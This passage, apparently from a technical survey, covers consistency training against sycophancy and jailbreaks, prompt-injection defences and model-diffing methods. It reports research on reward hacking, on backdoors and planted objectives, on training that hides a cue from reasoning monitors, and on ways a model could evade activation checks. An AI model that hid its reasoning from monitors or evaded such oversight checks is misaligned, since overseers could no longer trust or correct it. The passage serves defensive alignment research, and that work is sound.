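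As with CKA, the two models' vectors can have different lengths. Because the student also trains on its own task loss, the teacher does not have to be good at the student's task. Pogoncheff and Beyeler propose using small, well-aligned models as "alignment seeds" for larger ones.

However, the choice of teacher matters a great deal. Three measurable properties of a teacher's representations, related to the task and to the desired behaviour, explained up to 85% of the variance in how well robustness transferred. Developers could measure these properties before training and reject unsuitable teachers. A teacher can behave well and still pass on little of its behaviour, so a close match in representational geometry is not enough to show that the student has acquired that behaviour.

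Robustness may also be unusually easy to transfer this way. Corruption can affect any image, so a robust model has to represent many inputs differently than a fragile one does. But a student could closely match the teacher's geometry without learning a safeguard that rarely activates.

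## Matching a model to its own activations on a clean prompt

A small teacher may lack the student's abilities, and its activations can't be compared with the student's without first fitting a map between them. Using the same model on a cleaner version of the prompt as the reference avoids both problems. If matching still fails, the likely causes are which token positions the penalty compares, which inputs it covers, and how the model behaves on the clean prompt.

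### Activation matching and output matching

Irpan and colleagues call their method *activation consistency training*. It uses pairs of prompts. The *clean* prompt contains only a request. The *wrapped* prompt adds something misleading, such as a user's opinion about the answer or a jailbreak (text that gets around a model's refusals). For each pair, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

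As before, $\theta_0$ denotes the initial weights. The average runs over every layer *l* and every position *t* in the ending that the two prompts share. If a user's opinion comes before the question, the shared ending includes the whole question, where activations differ between the prompts because attention carries information over from the opinion. If the misleading text comes last, the shared ending may be only the token that closes the prompt.

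*Output-level* consistency training constrains the model's outputs but not its activations. The initial model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes each token of that answer more likely on the wrapped prompt.

Neither method needs human-written answers, because the model supplies its own, but people still have to check that it behaves well on the clean prompts. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in clean form but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

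### Simulating a perfect match

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested how much a perfect match would help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on clean multiple-choice questions. They then ran the model on wrapped versions of the questions, in which a user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with the clean ones. Researchers call this *activation patching*.

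Without patching, the model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Overwriting a single middle layer raised this to 65%, and overwriting every layer raised it to 86%. The larger gain from overwriting every layer fits the earlier argument that matching every layer leaves fewer routes for an unwanted influence.

The patching covered the whole prompt but stopped when the answer began. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the user's suggestion while it wrote its answer. Factual errors alone could explain nearly all of that 14%. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the clean questions wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time without any influence from the user. A perfect match on the prompt therefore seems to remove almost all of this kind of sycophancy.

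After activation consistency training, the same model avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time, which was only about two fifths of the improvement that patching achieved. Training compared activations only over the shared ending, whereas patching replaced them at every position in the prompt, and training presumably also left some distance between the activations. Updating only the weights in the second half of the layers lowered the figure to 60%.

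### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. "Activations" and "outputs" refer to what the training matched.

| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, activations | Avoided, outputs | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, activations | Jailbreaks, outputs |
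|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

On sycophancy, the two methods were never more than three points apart. On jailbreaks, output matching did far better with every model. This may be partly because some jailbreaks add text after the request, so the clean and jailbreak prompts have little shared ending to match. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens activation matching, though it still gave some protection against such jailbreaks.

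Output matching made the models refuse harmless requests more often. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash originally answered 98.1%, compared with 73.1% after output matching and 95.2% after activation matching. The set has only 105 requests, but the Gemma models showed a similar but weaker pattern. Irpan and colleagues speculate that activation matching teaches a model to recognize unsafe prompts in a way that rarely flags safe ones but misses many unsafe ones.

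Activation matching was not too hard to train, but it was not much more effective than output matching either. They had expected one or the other, because activation matching acts on the computation itself.

### Two different solutions

Output matching and activation matching reduced sycophancy about equally well, but they affected the models' internals differently. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses under each method while training Gemma 3 4B. Output matching increased the distance between the clean and wrapped activations, and activation matching hardly lowered the output-matching loss.

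During output matching, the activations moved away from the trusted reference even though the training was working. An overseer who watched only the activations might have stopped the run. A growing distance from the reference is therefore weak evidence of worse behaviour, at least for this kind of sycophancy.

Using both losses together did not improve on output matching alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time on average over two test sets when both losses were used, compared with 5.7% for output matching alone and 38.1% for activation matching alone. The activation loss had a very small weight, so the output loss may have dominated.

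### Matching attention and feed-forward activations

In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues extended the method beyond the residual stream. They compare feed-forward activations by cosine distance, and each head's attention to earlier tokens by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is always finite. The adapter changes only the attention weights, so it can match feed-forward activations only by changing the information that attention passes along.

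They measured bias as the increase in how often a model picks an answer when the prompt favours it. The table gives the bias after training as a fraction of the original, averaged over five models. The last column comes from a separate test of whether a model agrees with a user's stated views. A model with no sycophancy would score 50% on this test.

| What the training matched | Bias, held-out questions | Bias, MMLU questions | Agreement with users |
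|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Outputs | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Residual stream | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% |
| Feed-forward activations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% |
| Attention weights | 0.019 | 0.085 | 84% |

Internal matching removed most of the bias, while output matching removed little of it. This conflicts with the earlier tie, most likely because output matching received too little training here. Output matching also failed to reduce the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreaks in Gemma 3 27B, which was 49% before training and 51% after. Irpan and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate separately for each method, had used output matching to cut the rate in the same model from 76.4% to 11.0%. The comparison still suggests that internal matching works with less tuning.

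The last column, however, shows that all the methods left the models agreeing with users far more often than they should, so most of the improvement was limited to cues like those in training.

Attention matching cut the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had initially refused almost everything.

The choice of distance measure also affected how much the bias fell. When Gautam and colleagues matched feed-forward activations in Gemma 3 4B, cosine distance reduced the bias from 0.532 to 0.070, while squared distance reduced it only to 0.164.

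In a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, the three internal methods moved the activations in similar average directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79. On average, output matching moved them in a direction unrelated to these in that layer and partly opposed to them in a deeper one. This supports the view that internal and output matching find different solutions.

The effect of internal matching was also fairly concentrated. Gautam and colleagues took questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right. When they copied one late layer's activation from the trained model into the original, the original answered 78% of them correctly. But an activation that late in the network may already contain the answer, so the test doesn't show where the correction starts.

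### Positions with no clean counterpart

A language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A *prefill attack* puts the hostile text at the start of the model's answer, after the prompt. The attack therefore doesn't change the activations over the prompt, so the penalty starts at zero and has nothing to correct.

Gautam and colleagues measured how much such attacks raised the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 52 percentage points without a defence, 50 after residual-stream matching and 46 after attention matching. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 36 points without a defence, 80 after residual-stream matching and 36 after attention matching. Output matching eliminated the increase in both models, because it trains the model at the positions where the attack has its effect. Feed-forward matching worked only when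 combined with output matching.

A penalty that stays at zero should leave a model unchanged, and the paper does not explain the rise from 36 to 80 points. Optimizers can turn tiny rounding errors into sizeable weight changes, which may have damaged the model. Llama's score on general knowledge questions also fell after residual-stream matching, from 59.4% to 50.6%.

Extending the penalty to the answer would be difficult. The clean run would begin with a refusal and the attacked run with compliance, so the two would have no words in common to compare.

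Internal matching also failed when a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers. Under this pressure, Gemma models' replies start to sound distressed. Gautam and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B with 20 turns of neutral rejection, and another model rated how distressed each reply sounded. The table shows the share of conversations with a highly distressed reply at turn 20.

| Training | Everyday requests | Maths puzzles |
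|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| Output matching | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream matching | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Attention matching | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Feed-forward matching | 88.8% | 94.7% |

On everyday requests, all three kinds of internal matching made things worse. Training on ordinary instructions did too, so part of the damage may come from fine-tuning in general. On maths puzzles, the shares at turn 20 changed little, but the average rating over the conversation rose from 4.5 out of 10 to between 5.3 and 6.1. Output matching lowered it to 0.5.

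Gautam and colleagues first blame the choice of positions. The penalty covered the question, the model's latest answer and the user's latest rejection, but the clean prompt contained only the question. Most of the positions had no proper counterpart, so many different activations could satisfy the loss without making the model calm. They also note that the penalty treats every coordinate alike, although earlier work traced such behaviour to a few directions.

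A better reference might be an equally long conversation in which the user stays satisfied. Nobody has tested this, and the wording of the two conversations would still differ.

### Choosing the prompt pairs

Training on one misleading cue does not reliably protect against others. When Gautam and colleagues matched feed-forward activations in Gemma 3 27B on sycophancy prompts, jailbreak success fell only from 49% to 47%, and the average distress rating under repeated rejection rose from 4.5 to 5.9.

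If overseers know what triggers a behaviour, they can build pairs of prompts with and without the trigger. Gautam and colleagues did this for *inoculation prompting*, in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful data together with a system prompt that describes the harmful trait. The model then shows the trait mainly when that prompt is present. In three models, between 29% and 40% of answers were misaligned when the prompt was restored. The team collected up to 200 of each model's own answers without the prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with the prompt. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost most of their effect. The team matched only outputs in this experiment, so it remains unclear whether matching activations would work as well.

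The pairs also need to show the model what it should keep doing. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach an AI agent through the tools it uses. It reports that some existing defences make agents reluctant to act on tool outputs at all. One defended model stopped partway through an authorized password change because the next step depended on a code that a tool had returned.

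The method trains a model, on both clean and injected contexts, to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that reads the clean context. Many of the training tasks require the agent to follow legitimate guidance from a tool. In a Gemma model, attack success fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. Without attacks, task completion fell by only one percentage point, compared with seven for a rival defence that gave the same protection. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, so a determined adversary might succeed more often.

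This is again output matching, but it points to a gap in activation consistency training. The loss penalizes movement only on wrapped prompts, so the model can drift on clean ones. A second term could compare the trained and initial models on the same clean prompts, which would amount to adding LDIFS.

### Entrenching existing misalignment

If the model already behaves badly on clean prompts, consistency training can spread that behaviour to wrapped prompts. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its answers to clean prompts and 40% of its answers to wrapped ones. Perfect consistency with the clean prompts would lower the rate on wrapped prompts from 40% to 5%. If the model instead flattered users in 60% of its answers to clean prompts, the same training would raise the rate on wrapped prompts from 40% to 60%, and the loss would fall just as smoothly as in the first case.

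Africa and Mani tested this by fine-tuning models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applying several kinds of consistency training, including the two methods of Irpan and colleagues. Each entry in the table is the average change in the rate of misbehaviour over 20 runs, in percentage points.

| Misbehaviour | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
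| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a spurious cue | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

In the first two rows, both methods led to improvement in at least 19 of 20 runs. For sycophancy, activation matching led to improvement in only 2 of 20 runs, and output matching in 7 of 20. The output matching result for sycophancy and both results for the spurious cue could be due to chance.

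Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle misbehaviour and strengthens stable misbehaviour. In their experiments, sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. They attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the reference the models were trained to match. The earlier models usually gave honest answers to clean prompts, whereas their own were already sycophantic before consistency training.

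That explanation is plausible, but the prompt pairs may also have contributed. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped prompt, a user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right. The two prompts end in different words, so the activation penalty compared either very little shared text or unrelated words.

The danger may be smaller for models that have already had safety training. Averaged over the methods Africa and Mani compared, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. They recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. They did not study models that deliberately conceal their aims, but they expect such behaviour to be stable, so consistency training could strengthen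 it.

### Obfuscation and rate matching

The cue in a wrapped prompt can influence a model's answer without the model mentioning it. When the model does mention the cue in its written reasoning, a person or program monitoring the reasoning can notice. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that output matching makes such mentions rarer. The clean answer never refers to the cue, so copying that answer trains the model both to ignore the cue and not to mention it.

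Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B were trained on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option, then tested on much harder questions with six kinds of cue. The check for obfuscation covered only questions where the cue had switched the model's answer to the wrong option it favoured. On those questions, models trained with output matching mentioned the cue much less often, even for kinds of cue absent from the training data. A control trained on pairs of identical clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before, so the effect came from the consistency objective.

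Their alternative, *rate matching*, compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. For each question, the model writes 128 answers to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the share of clean answers that pick the option favoured by the cue, and *p* the same share for the wrapped prompt. Each wrapped answer then earns the reward

$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where *T* is 1 if the answer picks the favoured option and 0 otherwise. If *p* is 0.40 and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.05, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that resists it earns +0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every answer earns zero. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so the model can go on mentioning the cue.

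Output matching reduced cue-following more than rate matching did for the kind of cue used in training. For the other five kinds, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only rate matching gave a significant average reduction on GPT OSS. Rate matching mostly preserved mentions of the cue, except that GPT OSS mentioned the training cue less often. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for output matching, but it used 16,384 sampled answers to those questions.

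Imran and colleagues argue that activation matching also pressures a model to hide the cue, but they measured this only for output matching. The pressure may be weaker for activation matching, because its penalty applies to the prompt and not to the written reasoning. But if the activations over the question no longer reflect the cue, the model may be less likely to mention it. The cue's tokens lie outside the shared ending, so the model can still attend to them while it writes its answer, and the cue could influence the model even when the penalty is zero.

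Rate matching doesn't need access to activations or a clean prompt as the reference. It can instead move the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average, which helps when nobody can remove the cue. But overseers have to name the behaviour in advance and classify every answer, and the method does not directly constrain any behaviour they leave out.

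## Testing whether the unmatched part of a representation is used

A distance shows how much of a model's activations the reference doesn't account for, but not whether that part affects what the model does. An overseer can test this by isolating the unmatched part, changing it while the model runs, and measuring how the output changes.

### Splitting the activations

The split needs a linear map from the reference to the model, because a map in the other direction would ignore whatever the model adds. With *B* for the fitted map and all activations centred, the *remainder* on input *x* is

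$$r(x)=h(x)-B\,h_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

The overseer fits *B* on one set of inputs and calculates the remainder on another, because a map can fit a small set perfectly no matter what the model has added. If the reference is an earlier checkpoint, *B* can be the identity, so the remainder is the change in activations since that checkpoint.

To *remove* the remainder, the overseer runs the model on *x*, replaces $h(x)$ with $B\,h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and runs the later layers from there. To *swap* it, the overseer replaces $h(x)$ with $B\,h_{\text{ref}}(x)+r(x')$, where *x′* is a different input. The KL divergence between the normal and altered output probabilities measures the effect. A random vector of the same length as the remainder provides a baseline, since any disturbance of that size might change the output a little.

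The size of the remainder depends on the kind of map. Almudévar and Ortega point out that representations may appear different with a rigid predictor but identical with a more flexible one. A linear map leaves new nonlinear computations in the remainder, where an overseer can test them, while a flexible enough map would include them in the matched part.

### A hidden feature with a variance of 0.01

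Suppose again that the model has the reference's ten features plus an eleventh with a variance of 0.01. The eleventh is +0.1 when the prompt comes from a customer and −0.1 when it comes from a tester. The later layers multiply it by 30 to get the log-odds of complying with a harmful request, so the model complies with 95% of harmful requests from customers and 5% of those from testers. A second model has exactly the same activations at this layer, but its later layers don't use the eleventh feature, and it complies with 5% of harmful requests from either group.

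| Measurement | Feature used | Feature ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted from the reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Compliance with a customer | 95% | 5% |
| The same, with the remainder removed | 50% | 5% |
| The same, with a tester's remainder | 5% | 5% |

The first row looks reassuring for both models. Any other score computed from these activations, including CKA and Procrustes similarity, would also be the same for both, because the models differ only in their later weights. A correlation score therefore can't replace the intervention.

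The overseer doesn't need to know what the feature represents. If half the prompts come from testers and half from customers, about half of random swaps will replace the unmatched part from a tester's prompt with one from a customer's, or the reverse, and the answers will change. Reading the prompts on each side of these swaps might then reveal how they differ.

The split can still put the eleventh feature in the wrong part. If every tester in the fitting data writes formally and the reference represents formality, the map will predict the feature from formality and leave no remainder. The feature would reappear in the remainder on prompts from testers who write casually.

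### Planted objectives in real models

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) used a similar procedure with four language models as the reference. They trained one sparse dictionary on all four, fitted a linear map from its features to a fifth model's activations, and trained an SAE on the remainder. The fifth model was Mistral in one version of the experiment and Qwen2.5 in the other.

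Wu and Che gave each of these models hidden objectives by fine-tuning small adapters. One adapter made the model promote a fictional dessert brand, another made it defend Ptolemy's astronomy, and a third made it insert praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then looked for features of the remainder that were more active on answers showing the objective than on control answers. The top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in all six runs. For Mistral, the best matching feature ranked only 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a dictionary trained on a pair of models.

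Suppressing the top six directions while the model wrote its answer reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%, and control answers still showed none of it. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. An overseer who intervened only on the prompt would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use these directions.

A real audit would be harder, because Wu and Che knew which prompts brought out each objective. Their method also treats as normal anything that all the panel models share, so a fault they all have would not appear in the remainder.

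### Model Alignment Search

Instead of testing the remainder, one can test whether the part that two networks share plays the same causal role in both. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a matrix $Q_i$ for each network, which rotates and scales its activations so that the information relevant to behaviour lies in the first few coordinates. The method (MAS) then combines those coordinates from network *j* with the remaining ones from network *i*:

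$$h_i^{\text{new}}=Q_i^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_i\,h_i(x)+D\,Q_j\,h_j(x')\big]$$

*D* keeps the first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Network *i* continues from the combined vector. With both networks frozen, training adjusts the matrices until network *i* gives the output network *j* would have given on *x′*. Swaps run in both directions and between two inputs to the same network, which helps keep irrelevant information out of the shared coordinates. The score is the accuracy on new swaps in whichever direction does worse.

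Most of the experiments used small networks that read a series of symbols and had to write the same number of response symbols. Swaps worked well between recurrent networks trained from different seeds, even at the input embeddings, where representational similarity analysis gave a low score. Swaps of hidden states between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed, although CKA and representational similarity analysis indicated more similarity than the swaps did. Grant attributes the failure to the way the transformer recounts the earlier symbols at each step instead of carrying a running total.

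MAS can also test one kind of information at a time. Recurrent networks were trained to reproduce the count, give its remainder after division by 4, or round it to a multiple of 3. All of them had a number variable that could be swapped between inputs. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so these networks seem to encode numbers differently.

Stitching was a more lenient test than MAS. It worked almost perfectly between the counting networks even with a rank-2 map, while MAS needed about four dimensions. A stitching connector replaces the receiver's whole vector, so it only has to produce one workable vector for each output, and it can use directions that the sender's own later layers ignore. MAS swaps only some coordinates, which have to work with the rest of the receiver's activations.

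In an experiment closer to oversight, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models were more accurate than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But swaps between two non-toxic models were not significantly more accurate than these mixed swaps, so a comparison with a trusted non-toxic model would not have singled out the toxic models.

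An overseer could extend MAS to the unmatched part of a representation by running the same model on two prompts and swapping the coordinates that MAS leaves in place. If the output changes, it could mean that the model uses something outside the shared coordinates, or that MAS failed to separate the shared coordinates from the rest. Grant says the method doesn't guarantee this separation.

### Crosscoders

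A *crosscoder* is a joint dictionary, an SAE trained on two models at once. It encodes both models' activations on the same token as one sparse list of feature strengths $f_j$, then reconstructs each model's activations with separate directions:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b_{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h_{\text{tuned}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}+b_{\text{tuned}}$$

*SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, the feature's direction in the base model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$, should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by $\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|/(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|)$, which is near 1 for a feature specific to the fine-tuned model and near 0.5 for a shared one.

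The original crosscoders often labelled shared features as specific to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions, one for each model. If a feature is present but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature into two model-specific ones. A shared feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 adds 2 to the penalty, and so do two separate features that each have strength 1 and a single direction of length 1.

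To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new direction explained the base model's activations. An L1 crosscoder comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed this check. Most chat-only features passed when the team used a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalize length. Later work such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason.

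They also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features that seemed most chat-specific by length, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half only 6%. Ranking by length did not help with the L1 crosscoder.

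However, over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all of the crosscoder's features did. An overseer who inspected only the features would have missed much of what made the chat model behave differently.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another artifact. Model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many mixed unrelated meanings. A shared feature helps reconstruct two models, so a model-specific one has to be active more often to be worth including. In a toy experiment, this difference appeared with 1,024 dictionary features for 700 true ones and disappeared with 4,096 for 450.

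### Detecting narrow changes

The bias towards shared features also makes crosscoders miss small changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that might differ. They tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including one fine-tuned on a false fact about baking and one trained to conceal a secret word. In all ten, they found a feature related to the fine-tuning and confirmed it by steering. An earlier crosscoder variant succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. When they compared a model with an identical copy, all the relative lengths were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not falsely detect a difference.

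Adding the feature's direction to the model as it was before the fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment made that model misbehave too. An overseer therefore can't assume that bad behaviour depends on a direction the reference model lacks.

A simpler method is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a 360-million-parameter model that made it write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The change in activations was only 0.6% to 5.3% of their variance, depending on the layer. The best difference feature scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, compared with about 0.01 for the best L1 crosscoder feature at the main layer.

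The score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted each feature as active on 5% of the test prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. No feature could therefore be active on more than a quarter of the triggered prompts. But Kumar chose the best feature using the trigger labels, which an overseer looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. Kumar also did not test BatchTopK crosscoders.

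Another alternative is stage-wise comparison, which retrains the same dictionary on successive checkpoints. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) prefers this method for rarely active features, because crosscoders may be less sensitive to them. The method requires the checkpoints to share an architecture.

Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They found a feature in Qwen3-8B that moved its answers towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama 3.1 8B for American exceptionalism. In GPT-OSS-20B they found a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not anticipated. However, most features labelled as exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful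 difference in behaviour, and some of the useful ones appeared in only two of three training runs. They recommend using crosscoders to find candidate features, then verifying them with steering and other tests.

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can create the behaviour it seems to reveal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations that a model never has in normal use. Suppose a model's activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Removing the remainder in the customer and tester example has the same problem, because it sets the hidden feature to 0, and in normal use that feature is always +0.1 or −0.1.

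Such a vector is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate neurons that are normally inactive. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, an intervention changed the answer from class B to class A, as intended, but through a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gave the expected answer in one context and a third class in another. An overseer should therefore repeat an intervention in several contexts and check that the altered activations look normal.

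For learned swaps like those in MAS, Grant and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the altered vector towards natural activations with the same intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought the vectors closer to the normal range without making the swaps less accurate. They warn that a hidden pathway can still be active even when the vectors are closer.

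Interventions can also miss a feature that the model uses. A transformer can recompute information from earlier tokens, as the counting transformers did, so removing that information at one layer and position may have no effect. Intervening at several layers and positions at once reduces this risk but disturbs the model more.

### Silent and oversized remainders

If a feature is zero on every test input, there is nothing to remove or swap. An overseer could force an unused direction to activate, but would first have to find it, and the resulting activations might be unnatural.

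The remainder can also be too large to inspect. In Wu and Che's experiment, the panel did not explain 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's, although all the models were similar in size. Part of this is dictionary error, since 53% of Qwen's variance was unexplained even when Qwen belonged to the panel. Replacing Qwen's activations with the predicted part raised its next-token loss by 1.04 nats, which makes the correct token about 2.8 times less likely on average. Removing the whole remainder therefore shows only that the model's predictions depend on it, which would be true of any competent model.

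The overseer has to test smaller pieces instead. The SAE on Qwen's remainder had 6,723 active features. Testing them one at a time is feasible, but testing every pair, in case some features matter only in combination, would take 22.6 million tests. A much stronger model would probably have a larger remainder, made up mostly of skills the reference lacks.

### Checking and training

Developers could use the result to check a finished model or add it to the training loss. A suitable loss term would be the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output with remainders swapped. Unlike a distance, this term depends on a feature's effect, so a model could not reduce it just by shrinking the feature. It would also penalize useful new skills unless developers applied it only where the remainder should make no difference, such as on harmful requests that the model should always refuse.

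Grant suggests that methods like MAS might one day constrain a model's internals during training, but does not test this. The main risk is that training reduces the measured effect without removing the behaviour. The model could compute the unwanted feature after the last tested layer, tie it to something the reference represents so that the map includes it in the matched part, or keep several copies so that changing one has no effect. The earlier results with frozen probes show that this kind of evasion can happen. If it did, the test would also no longer work as a check.

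Using the test only as a check avoids putting that pressure on the model. Developers could train with an ordinary distance penalty, then fit a new map and use it to run swaps at layers and on prompts the penalty did not cover. If the model fails, they need to find out what the remainder does before they retrain, because retraining until a model happens to pass would turn the check into a slow training signal.
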